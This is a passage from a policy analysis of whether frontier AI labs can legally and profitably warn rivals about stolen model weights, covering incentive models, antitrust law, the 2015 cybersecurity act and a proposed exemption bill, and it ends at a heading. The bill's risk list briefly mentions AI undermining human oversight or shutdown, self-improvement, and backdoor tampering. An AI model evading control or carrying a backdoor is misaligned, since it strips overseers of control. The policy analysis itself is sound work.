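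How much those later incidents matter depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit at the next incident. If δ is 0.5, A treats 100 at the next incident as worth 50 now. All the future warnings together are worth 8.5 × δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 3 when δ is at least 3/11.5, or about 0.26.

Most established companies would easily meet that threshold. If incidents come two years apart and A values money 20% less for each year it has to wait, its discount factor is 0.64. But the factor must also include the chance that both labs will still be competing. If A puts that chance at 40%, the factor drops to just under 0.26 and A stops warning. A lab that expects its next model to decide the race would have an even lower factor.

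B also has to find out that A kept quiet. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, studied this problem in a group of firms that interact repeatedly. In their model, a firm always loses more than it gains by disclosing in a single round, so nobody discloses, though each firm would be better off if all did. In their simplest example with six firms, this is true when a firm gains more from each other firm's disclosure than a fifth of what it loses by disclosing.

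Sufficiently patient firms can provably sustain nearly full sharing even if nobody can be sure who is honest. An outside body can publish imperfect ratings of each firm's honesty, or the firms can compare their suspicions through a common platform. The drawback is that an honest firm sometimes gets punished by mistake.

When weights are stolen, evidence of any kind is hard to get. Naghizadeh and Liu assumed that an observer spots concealment more than half the time and rarely accuses an honest firm. That assumption is optimistic for a theft that even the victim may miss. B might discover A's silence if investigators found traces of the same intruder at both labs, but A could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had never noticed the intruder. This excuse is less believable from a lab that is well placed to detect attacks.

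### What weakens the bargain

Small changes to the invented example can make mutual warning much harder to sustain. The table shows how much patience A needs in each case.

| Change | A's loss from one warning | A's average gain per incident from mutual warning | Lowest δ at which A warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 8.5 | 0.26 |
| B discovers A's silence only half the time | 3 | 8.5 | 0.41 |
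| Each warning has a 10% chance of a leak that costs the sender 30 | 6 | 7 | 0.46 |
| The intruder hits A first in 80% of incidents | 3 | 1.6 | 0.65 |
| The intruder hits A first in 90% of incidents | 3 | −0.7 | None |

Leaks make each warning more harmful to its sender and reduce the value of the whole sharing arrangement. They have happened before. Gal-Or and Ghose described a January 2003 dispute in which the security company NGSS accused CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security problems, of passing NGSS's reports to potential competitors. NGSS cut its ties with the centre. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list. A leaked warning about an intruder can also alert the intruder, which makes the warning less useful to B.

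Sharing can also fail when one lab contributes much more than the other. The lab with the best security team, or the model attackers most want, will tend to find intruders first, so it sends most of the warnings and receives few. If A finds the intruder first in more than about 87% of incidents, it loses by taking part, however patient it is. The weaker lab might give A a reason to take part by contributing something else, such as malware analysis. With more than two labs, A may also get useful warnings from a third.

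Suppose B's owner has decided to stop developing frontier models. B will send A no more warnings, so A has no future ones to lose by staying silent. But A also gains less from a theft at B, which will soon stop competing with it. If *g* falls from 15 to zero, A breaks even on the warning, and a modest concern for its reputation with the other labs would make the warning worthwhile. The bigger worry is that B may not warn A during its last months, since B no longer needs A's help.

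Even a departure far in the future can discourage labs from warning each other now if both know exactly which incident will be the last. Neither has a reason to warn the other about the last incident, so neither loses anything by keeping quiet about the one before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. This is less of a problem for real labs because they don't know when the last incident will come.

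### The competitive worries

The cost *c* and the gain *g* stand for several worries that a lab's executives are likely to raise when the security team asks to call a competitor. One is fear of breaking antitrust law, which adds to *c*. The others are commercial or legal.

Embarrassment is perhaps the most immediate reason not to warn a rival. In a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cited, about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an industry sharing centre. The survey is old and does not show how much of this silence came from embarrassment. A lab can make a warning less embarrassing by describing the intruder without saying whether the theft succeeded. It can also send the warning through an intermediary that removes its name, though with so few frontier labs the recipient may guess who sent it. The recipient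 also has a reason to be discreet, because it may later need to send a warning itself.

Either firm might try to take the other's customers. B's sales staff might tell A's customers that A has had a break-in. Naghizadeh and Liu also noted that a firm may hide a way of stopping an attack in the hope of gaining a breached competitor's customers. A can guard against misuse by sending the warning only to B's security staff, under agreed limits on how they use it. If B breaks those limits, it risks losing future warnings.

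A's hope of winning B's customers is harder to argue against, because it may be realistic. But A may not be the one who benefits from a theft at B. A thief who sells cheap access to B's model takes business from A too, and some of B's customers may lose confidence in AI companies generally.

Engineers may worry that a warning will reveal the model's architecture or the layout of the company's systems. File sizes and server names can give away more than the sender intended, so someone at the lab has to check the message before it goes out. The worry doesn't justify sending nothing, since indicators like those in the "gpu-healthcheck" example reveal nothing about the model. But if the check takes a week, the warning may arrive too late.

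A warning creates a written record, which customers or investors who sue over the breach could use to show what the lab knew and when. Gal-Or and Ghose reported similar concerns about liability for information that companies had shared in good faith. They also mentioned the fear that outsiders could obtain such information under the US Freedom of Information Act, but that law covers government records and would not apply to a message sent only between two companies.

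Most of a lab's legal risk comes from the breach itself, and its logs and emails will usually show what it knew. A short warning to a rival that sticks to technical facts adds little to that evidence. The lab should avoid guessing in writing about who was at fault, and its lawyers can approve a standard form for warnings before any attack.

The last worry is that a warning could lower the company's share price, particularly just before a stock-market listing such as the one Anthropic has filed for. Naghizadeh and Liu cited two studies that found that companies lost market value after announcing a breach. Those announcements were public, but a warning to a peer lab is private, so the expected loss is the fall in market value multiplied by the chance that the warning leaks.

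A company that is selling shares may also have to tell investors about a serious theft whether or not it warns anyone else. The warning then mainly changes who hears first, which matters less if the warning leaves out what the intruder took. A listing still gives executives a strong reason to delay the warning for a few weeks. In the invented example, if a leak during those weeks would cost A 300 instead of 30, a 10% chance of a leak would raise A's expected loss from the warning to 33. B would gain only 20, so the two labs would be better off in total if A kept quiet, unless A could make a leak much less likely.

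## What US and EU competition law allows now

A frontier lab that sends a rival the traces of an intruder runs very little risk under competition law (called antitrust law in the US) in either the US or the EU. The risk grows as the labs move from discussing the intruder to discussing their own models and plans. A security team will probably still have to ask its company's lawyers before warning a competitor. The lawyers will worry because competition law is meant to stop competitors from cooperating when they should be competing, and private talks between two frontier labs about their problems can look suspicious.

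### Agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court decided in 1911 that the ban covers only unreasonable restraints, because a literal reading would outlaw ordinary business contracts, which all limit what the parties can do.

Courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, without asking whether they did any harm. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or share out customers usually fall into this group. The Justice Department can prosecute them as crimes, and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years.

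Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs harm against benefit. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, for instance by raising prices or slowing innovation. The companies can then point to a benefit that justifies the agreement, and the plaintiff can reply that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, so companies must consider lawsuits from customers as well as the government.

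Rivals who defend an agreement by its benefits normally have to show a benefit to competition, and safety alone is a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court reasoned that this amounted to claiming that competition itself was harmful.

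Exchanges of information usually fall under the rule of reason too, unless they are part of a price-fixing or similar agreement. Courts look mainly at what the companies exchanged and how many companies dominate the industry. *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969) involved 18 makers of cardboard boxes that accounted for about 90% of shipments from plants in the southeastern US. On request, they told each other what they had last charged a particular customer. The Supreme Court found the exchange unlawful because it kept prices from falling, even though the companies had not agreed to charge any particular price.

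Frontier AI has fewer leading companies than that, so exchanging competitively sensitive information, such as prices, compute plans or release dates, would be at least as worrying. But sharing an intruder's IP address doesn't reveal such information.

A violation of Section 1 also requires an agreement of some kind. A lab that warns a competitor once, without being asked, probably hasn't made one. A standing arrangement like the Forum's is an agreement, so its members need to be able to defend it under the rule of reason.

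### The 2014 statement on cybersecurity

Companies in other industries worried about antitrust law long before the frontier labs did. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, found that some companies hesitated to share threat information, especially with competitors, because their lawyers had told them it might raise antitrust concerns. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* recounts that the agencies responded with a joint policy statement saying that antitrust is not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

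The agencies said they would judge such sharing under the rule of reason and that it was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Threat information is usually technical, and sharing it makes networks safer. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, the statement covers information such as indicators, threat signatures and defensive measures, which is very different from information about prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans.

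The agencies also had a precedent from 2000, when the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the electricity industry, that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange security information.

However, the statement only described how two federal agencies would use their powers. It could not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing, and companies remained worried enough that Congress passed legislation the following year.

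### The exemption in the 2015 Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 contains an explicit antitrust exemption, at 6 U.S.C. 1503(e). Private entities do not violate antitrust law when they exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a defensive measure for cybersecurity purposes, or when they help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. A lab can therefore send a competitor an intruder's IP address and lend it an analyst to help investigate.

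The exemption depends on several definitions, including that of a cybersecurity threat. The U.S. Code (2020) defines this as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or the information on it. Copying weights without permission is plainly an attack on confidentiality.

A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any item on a list, which Pillsbury's *Cyber Threat Indicator* reproduces. The list includes suspicious reconnaissance, security vulnerabilities, methods of defeating a security control, and the harm an incident caused, along with a description of the information that left the network. The word "necessary" limits what counts as an indicator. A lab may need to say that someone copied model weights, but it rarely needs to say how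 well the model performs on coding tests.

The Act has three main exclusions:

- **Consumer terms.** An action is not a cybersecurity threat if all it does is violate a consumer term of service or licensing agreement.
- **Anticompetitive conduct.** Section 108 of the U.S. Congress' *Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2015), now 6 U.S.C. 1507, gives no permission for price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation or boycotts. Nor does it permit exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists or plans for future competition.
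- **Foreign powers.** The definition of a private entity in the U.S. Code leaves out foreign powers, which include companies that a foreign government directs and controls. A privately run foreign lab, such as Mistral in France, can still qualify.

The exemption covers state antitrust law as far as that law is consistent with federal law, and section 108 overrides state laws that restrict sharing that the Act authorises. The Act therefore protects a lab from more potential lawsuits than the 2014 statement could.

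In return, before a lab sends an indicator, it must remove any information that it knows identifies a specific person and that is not directly related to the threat, or use software that does this. In the invented "gpu-healthcheck" case, the login records might include the names of engineers who were innocently using the same storage server at 03:40, and the lab would have to delete those names.

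Deciding whether to share a name is harder when the suspected intruder is a job applicant. A spy's false name is directly related to the threat and may be the only thing a peer lab can search for, so the sender can probably include it. The sender should add that the name may belong to a real person whose identity the spy has stolen. If an applicant lied about their work history but there is no sign that they tried to get into the company's systems, the lie might not be a cybersecurity threat.

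The recipient must also protect the indicators against unauthorised access and obey any lawful restrictions that the sender places on their use. If lab A tells lab B to keep a warning within its security team, lab B is legally bound to do so. Sending one warning does not oblige lab A to send more, since the Act gives recipients no right to similar information in future.

### Whether the Act is still in force

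At the start of December 2026, the Act was in force but due to expire after 11 December. News reports often call it "CISA 2015", though it is separate from the federal agency CISA.

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, which ended on 30 September 2025. Since then it has renewed the Act for short periods, mostly as part of laws that fund the government. The Act has lapsed twice, the second time for several days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The law that ended the second lapse also renewed the Act retroactively from its original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

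| Period | Status of the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| Until 30 September 2025 | In force under the original term |
| October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed, later covered retroactively |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed, later covered retroactively |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |

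Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported the latest extension, which President Trump signed on 2 September, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. The 11 December deadline still stood on 3 December, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described another stopgap as apparently inevitable, but a stopgap would extend the Act only if Congress included an extension in it.

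Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the cyber threat-sharing law until 2035 through the annual defence bill, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A long renewal has support in both parties. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, is the obstacle, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He wants the law to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Republicans lose their Senate majority, and with it the committee chair, in January 2027, which may make a long renewal easier.

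If the Act lapses, a warning that a lab sent earlier stays protected, because the expiry clause keeps the Act in effect for actions taken before it expired. A lab that sends a warning after the lapse would have to rely on the Sherman Act's ordinary rules and the 2014 statement. It might get retroactive protection later, as companies did in February, but it couldn't safely rely on that.

The lab should send a technical warning even if the Act lapses. Just Security acknowledged that the Act may not have changed much about what antitrust law permits, and that its main benefit was certainty. A lapse makes lawyers less comfortable, but sharing an internet address is still different from sharing prices.

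### Article 101 in the EU

The 2015 Act offers no protection against EU competition law, which applies to American labs when their conduct affects competition in the EU. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" that may affect trade between member states and that have the object or effect of restricting competition. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

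If an agreement restricts competition by its object, the Commission does not need to prove that it had any harmful effect. This resembles the American per se rule, and price-fixing is the obvious example. In other cases the Commission has to show a likely effect. Unlike in the US, companies can try to justify even an agreement that restricts competition by object, under Article 101(3). They have to show that it improves production, distribution or technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable, and that enough competition remains.

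Competitors can engage in a concerted practice without reaching an agreement, if they knowingly coordinate when they should be deciding independently. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone companies, the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough. The court also presumes that a company that stays in the market will use what it heard. A lab that receives a competitor's launch date in a security warning therefore can't defend itself by saying that it only listened. It should object in writing and keep the date from its product staff.

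Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, exchanging information carries more legal risk if the information is recent, detailed and private, and if few companies compete. The riskiest kinds include future prices, planned output and the features of future products that matter to customers. An intruder's IP address falls into none of these categories, but the capabilities of an unreleased model may well count as future product features.

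Technical cooperation can still break the law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The carmakers' engineers were allowed to discuss some technical standards, but the companies also agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. Frontier developers could make the same mistake if an exchange about threats turned into an understanding about how much security each would provide.

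The EU encourages companies to share information about threats. Its 2022 network security directive, NIS2, requires member states to ensure that organisations can do so voluntarily, including by exchanging indicators of compromise. But the directive's preamble says this sharing must follow competition and data protection rules, so the directive contains no equivalent of the American exemption. An IP address can count as personal data under EU law, though the law recognises network security as a legitimate reason for using it.

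### Six things a lab might send

The hypothetical lab from earlier could tell a competitor the address of the rented server, how the intruder got in, that a model was stolen, and what that model can do. Suppose it has also noticed a group of accounts distilling another of its models, and that its chief executive would like all the frontier labs to postpone their next releases until they have improved their security.

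| Item | Does the 2015 Act's exemption cover it? | Risk under ordinary US and EU competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious address | Yes | Very low |
| Method of entry | Yes | Low, unless the labs agree to boycott a supplier |
| Description of what was taken | Yes, as far as necessary to describe the theft | Low for a brief description, higher for details of an unreleased model |
| The stolen model's capabilities | Uncertain; at best, only those that threaten computer systems | Low if already public, higher for an unreleased model |
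| Distillation account pattern | Disputed | Low for technical traces, higher for customer lists or a joint ban |
| Proposal to delay releases together | Almost certainly not | High |

The address and the method of entry are the safest to share. The Act covers both, and a competitor can't use them for much except looking for the intruder. If the intruder came in through a supplier's software, the affected lab can name the supplier and describe the flaw. Each lab can then decide for itself whether to keep buying from that supplier, but an agreement among them to stop could be an unlawful boycott.

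Describing what was taken requires more care, because the Act explicitly mentions descriptions of stolen information but excludes cost information and plans for future competition. "Model weights, about two terabytes" should be fine, but "The weights of the model we're launching in March, which costs half as much to run as our current one" includes a release date and a cost, which no competitor needs to find an intruder.

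The fourth item is harder to classify because it concerns what the thief might do next. If the model can find flaws in widely used software, a lab could argue that the model's capabilities are part of the potential harm from the theft. That argument doesn't work for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since such a weapon doesn't threaten a computer system. Ordinary antitrust law might still allow the warning. A lab can reduce the antitrust risk by giving peer labs only the description it gives hospitals and software makers, and sending it to all of them at the same time, so that competitors get no private preview of an unreleased product.

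Lawyers could argue either way about distillation. A distiller that opens accounts under false names and hides behind a network of proxies does more than violate a consumer term of service, and the accounts may be on business terms anyway. But it has not broken into anything, and the developer sells access to the outputs that the distiller collects, so it is not obvious that collecting them harms the confidentiality of the developer's systems.

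Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he could make "a good argument" that the Act's definitions cover much of what AI companies need. He also wanted Congress to update those definitions for distillation. Just Security concluded that the Act does not cover the current set of AI risks. That is too pessimistic for intruders who steal weights, because Congress had break-ins like these in mind in 2015.

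Distillation raises a second complication because the suspects are also paying customers, so an overly broad list of accounts could look like one of the customer lists that the Act excludes. According to Just Security, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has identified network origins, patterns of behaviour and scrambled fingerprints of prompts as useful things to share. It is safer for each lab to receive these technical traces, search its own accounts and decide by itself whom to ban. If the labs agree not to serve a certain company, they are acting jointly rather than only sharing information.

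A joint delay carries the most legal risk of the six. Just Security warned that coordination over limited releases could resemble a restriction of output, which might be illegal per se. A court might instead apply the rule of reason because the agreement is so unusual, but the labs would then have to rely on a safety argument similar to the one that the engineers lost. The 2015 Act would offer little protection. A lab could claim that delaying a dangerous model mitigates a cybersecurity threat, but the exemption covers exchanging threat information and giving assistance, and joint release planning is close to the conduct that section 108 excludes. The Schiff–Banks bill would protect some joint delays if Congress passed it.

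Even proposing a delay to competitors is risky. The FTC has pursued companies for inviting a competitor to collude even when the competitor never accepted, as it did with the truck rental company U-Haul in 2010. In Europe, a competitor that receives the proposal and says nothing may also face liability. A lab can still decide on its own to delay its model, but it can't safely make the delay part of a bargain with its competitors.

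The intrusion data is the best protected and the joint delay the least. The order in between is less clear, because information with stronger legal cover can also be more commercially sensitive. A description of stolen weights has stronger cover under the Act than a distillation pattern, but a competitor could learn much more from a carelessly written description.

### How much does legal fear deter sharing?

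The best-known evidence that antitrust law holds the labs back is the testimony that Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, gave to a subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee on 4 June 2026. In his written statement, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked for clear guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law, and added in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

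Just Security quoted stronger remarks from Meserole's testimony. He said the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

Meserole's complaint was about distillation. It fits the law fairly well, because identifying a distiller mostly takes technical information, but countering one may take joint decisions about customers or releases. He did not say that antitrust law had stopped anyone from reporting an intruder, and in the same written statement he described the Forum's existing channel for sharing information about threats. His statement therefore doesn't show that labs can't legally warn each other about weight theft.

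According to Just Security, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argued in a 2024 analysis that without guidance or a safe harbour (a rule that protects companies that meet set conditions), "risk-averse in-house legal teams" were unlikely to allow much communication between ordinary employees of different labs. This is plausible, because a lawyer may face years of litigation for wrongly approving a conversation but will probably face no consequences for wrongly blocking one. However, it is a forecast and does not document any warning that lawyers blocked.

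Just Security added that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' concerns in off-the-record discussions. The article was written by people with an interest in the matter, who drafted an earlier proposal for legislation and advised the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill. But they also mentioned competitive pressure and personal rivalries as reasons for the lack of cooperation. Those motives are hard to separate from legal fear, because it is easier for a developer to tell Congress that its lawyers object than to admit it would rather not warn a competitor.

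If companies needed legal protection to share threat information, they should have shared much less during the year of lapses and short renewals. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he worried that the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. This is weak evidence, because it is one person's impression and the protection was in force for most of the year. The frontier labs are also more like those new organisations than like the established members of his alliance. Legal fear probably does slow the labs down, but more when they discuss distillation or release plans than when they pass on an intruder's address.

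### Guidance that is missing or slow

The labs' lawyers have less official guidance than they used to. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaborations among competitors, without replacing them. The FTC's commissioners voted three to two for the withdrawal. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission, voted against it.

The withdrawal of the guidelines may matter less to frontier labs than it first appears. The guidelines did not specifically address AI. Their best-known safe harbour covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, and the Forum's members would almost certainly have exceeded that. Lawyers did lose an official explanation of how the agencies would analyse an unusual arrangement. The withdrawal did not affect the 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which the head of the Justice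 Department's Antitrust Division was still referring to in September 2026.

The agencies have since asked for public comments on new guidelines. Just Security listed RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute among the organisations that urged the agencies to cover cooperation on AI security. As of late September 2026, the Justice Department was still considering guidance on AI safety, according to reports cited in the Mondaq article.

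Companies that want an answer sooner can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both often take months, Just Security noted, so they are too slow to help a lab that has just discovered an intruder. Another law reduces the antitrust risk for joint research ventures that notify the government, but it generally requires a more formal arrangement than a phone call between security teams.

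The delay matters less if labs request a review before an attack. They can't predict which address an intruder will use, but they know what kinds of indicators a warning will contain. Two or more labs could ask the Justice Department to review a standard form for these warnings and rules on who may read them. The electricity industry did much the same in 2000. A favourable letter would not bind private plaintiffs or the states, though a court might find it persuasive. It would also apply only to what the labs had described, so a letter about reporting intruders would not cover a discussion of release dates during a call about an attack.

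## The proposed antitrust exemption and its critics

The Schiff–Banks bill would do little for a lab that only wants to send a competitor an intruder's network address, because the 2015 Act already covers that. It would help more if the lab wanted to describe what a stolen model can do, share information about distillation, or agree with competitors to delay a release. Most critics of AI antitrust exemptions in 2026 were worried about joint delays, but the public debate rarely distinguished these from warnings about attacks.

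### The six covered risks

Everything in the U.S. Senate's text of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* depends on the phrase "covered artificial intelligence security risk". It means the potential for AI to do at least one of six things:

1. Fall into the hands of a covered nation, for example through theft or distillation, in a way that poses a significant threat to national security.
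2. Substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. Disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, badly enough to have a significant effect on security or public health.
4. Substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, control or shut down the AI.
5. Improve itself or other AI without human direction, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any harm in items 1 to 4.
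6. Be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any harm in items 1 to 5, or that benefits a covered nation or happens under its direction.

The covered nations are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, as Just Security explained. The bill applies the same rules to any entity that one of them owns, controls or directs.

The sixth risk matters most for weight theft because the bill's definition of unauthorised access expressly includes copying model weights. The definition also includes systematically querying a model to distil it, and tampering with a model, for instance by planting a backdoor.

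### What the bill would allow

Companies acting in good faith could exchange information or assistance relating to a covered risk without telling the government. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff.

A separate exemption in the bill would let companies agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need the department's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length for a delay. The department would have to keep the notice from the public.

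Both exemptions require an "exclusive purpose", but the bill's definition allows an insubstantial part of the action to have another purpose. An hour-long call between two security teams about an intruder would probably still qualify if they spent two minutes discussing next month's conference, but probably not if they spent 20 minutes comparing launch plans.

The exemption for exchanging information does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The 2015 Act has similar exclusions but also covers customer lists and plans for future competition. The bill leaves these out, perhaps because labs trying to stop a distiller may have to discuss suspicious customers and future releases.

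These exclusions do not apply to the exemption for joint delays. If several labs agreed to stop serving a suspected distiller, that could count as a boycott, which the information exemption doesn't protect. The labs might still be able to defend the agreement as a joint limit on the use of their models, if they had notified the Justice Department first.

A company that receives information keeps its protection only if it uses the information for security and has reasonable internal controls to stop other uses. If lab B's security chief forwards lab A's warning to the sales team, B may lose its protection, but B's mistake would not affect A's protection.

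The exemption is an affirmative defence, so somebody can still sue the company, which must then prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and only for the purpose the exemption allows. This may reassure lawyers less than the sponsors hope, because a plaintiff might get to search the company's emails for other motives before a court decides whether the exemption applies.

The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction against the conduct. Even if the companies proved their good intentions, the court could grant one if the Attorney General showed that the conduct was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. For example, a six-month delay by American labs might increase those risks by giving a Chinese developer time to catch up. Higher prices or slower innovation alone would not justify an injunction.

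### Three possible thieves

In the hypothetical case described earlier, the "gpu-healthcheck" program sends weights to a rented server abroad. The lab can see the server's address but not who is paying for it, and which covered risk applies depends on who that is.

| Who took the weights | Best-fitting covered risk | What the lab would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese state group | Unauthorised access that benefits a covered nation | A link to the Chinese state |
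| A criminal gang | Unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of another listed harm | That the model could, for example, substantially help someone build a cyber weapon |
| An insider selling to an unknown buyer | Unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of another listed harm | That the model is dangerous in most hands, or that a covered nation may well be the buyer |

The Chinese state group is the easiest case because the sixth risk requires only that the access benefit China. Its theft would probably fit the first risk too, but the lab would then have to show a significant threat to national security.

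If a gang took the weights, the answer would depend on what the model can do. The model in the invented case can find and exploit flaws in widely used software with little human help, so it would easily qualify. An older model mainly good at writing advertisements might not. The gang could also resell the weights to a covered nation, but the lab would need some reason to think that likely.

An insider may have had permission to work with the weights, but that probably wouldn't matter, because the definition of unauthorised access explicitly includes copying them. The unknown buyer is more of a problem. A dangerous model would qualify no matter who bought it, but with a less capable one, the lab would have to argue that a covered nation was a likely buyer.

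The lab could call a competitor before resolving any of this. The bill requires only a potential or substantial risk, and the lab would have to prove its good faith and purpose only if someone sued.

### What the bill adds to the 2015 Act

The bill adds almost nothing to existing law on sharing the intrusion data itself. The 2015 Act covers the server's address, the program's fingerprint and the suspicious logins in all three cases, no matter how harmless the model is. Senator Adam Schiff's office acknowledged in its one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, that current law already permits companies to share information about cyber threats.

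The bill also attaches more conditions than the 2015 Act, including the exclusive-purpose requirement and the burden of proof. But it does not narrow the 2015 Act, so a lab could still rely on that law to share technical traces.

The new law would have no expiry date, so it would be a useful backup if the 2015 Act lapsed again. It borrows some definitions from the 2015 Act, but a court could probably still consult them after a lapse.

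The proposed exemption would have a larger effect on information other than traces of an intrusion. A lab could warn its peers that a stolen model might help someone make a biological weapon, a warning the 2015 Act does not cover. It could also report that a foreign agent had offered an engineer money for weights, even if nobody had yet touched a company machine. It could share distillation patterns with much less legal doubt, if the distillation fitted one of the six risks.

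A lab that wanted to share both kinds of information could send the indicators in one message, relying on the 2015 Act, and describe the model's capabilities in another, relying on the new exemption. An argument about the second message would then be less likely to delay the first.

### The case for an exemption

The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against China, with distillation as the leading example. Google was the only frontier developer on the list of endorsers that Senator Adam Schiff's office published in July. Other endorsers included Health-ISAC, several AI safety groups and the Law Reform Institute, which had advised the sponsors. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI said that companies protected from legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent".

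The Law Reform Institute makes its fullest argument in the *Just Security* article, which treats distillation and rushed releases as problems no company can solve alone. If several American labs have similar models, one lab gains little by restricting access to its own, because a Chinese developer can distil another lab's. But if all the labs restrict access for a while, the developer has to wait.

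The article makes a similar argument about government testing. A recent executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review before companies release new frontier models. Several labs might accept a longer review, but each might fear falling behind if it did so alone. An agreement among them would remove that fear but could violate antitrust law.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a related but different waiver in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026. He proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on development. For instance, they might agree that a model able to exploit software flaws must pass certain safety tests before anyone develops it further. He also suggested limits on training compute and on using AI to improve AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. The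 Indian Express reported that he wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Amodei's proposed waiver was about safety talks and the pace of development. A lab doesn't need it to report an intruder, and the case for it doesn't depend on whether antitrust law blocks such reports.

### Objections to joint slowdowns

The best-known critics all spoke within about a week of Amodei's essay, and their objections mostly fit joint slowdowns better than warnings about attacks.

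FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, The Indian Express reported. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He worried that established companies would use regulation to keep new competitors out while the exemption let them cooperate. He said the combination sounded like "moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

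Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has an interest in the outcome, but this does not make his worry unreasonable. If the three largest labs agreed on a limit for training compute, for example, regulators might come to expect the same of smaller companies that had no say in it.

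Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who led the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, saw no need for special treatment. Khan argued that existing laws can deal with dangerous or defective products. Kanter said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make their products safe.

Kanter is right about many safety problems. If lab A's safeguards are weak, A can repair them and delay its own release without asking anyone. Acting alone is harder when several labs are about to release equally dangerous models. Suppose A and B each have a model that finds software flaws, and software makers need 60 more days to write patches. They get those 60 days only if both labs wait. If A waits alone, attackers can use B's model on the original date, and A loses 60 days of sales for very little benefit.

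But the customers of both labs then have to wait too, and they can't switch to the other lab's new model. Competition law exists to prevent this kind of harm. Holland & Knight thought a court would take a very different view of an agreement to fund safety research together that let each lab set its own schedule.

The Just Security article concluded that the bill's safeguards would make abuse "highly unlikely", which seems too confident for joint delays. Customers could still sue over a delay that did not qualify for the exemption, but they might not know that the labs had agreed to one, because the notice is secret. The Justice Department would know, but it could not stop a genuine safety agreement simply because it harmed customers too much. Limiting the length of each delay and eventually publishing the notices would make the exemption easier to defend.

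### Objections to exchanging threat data

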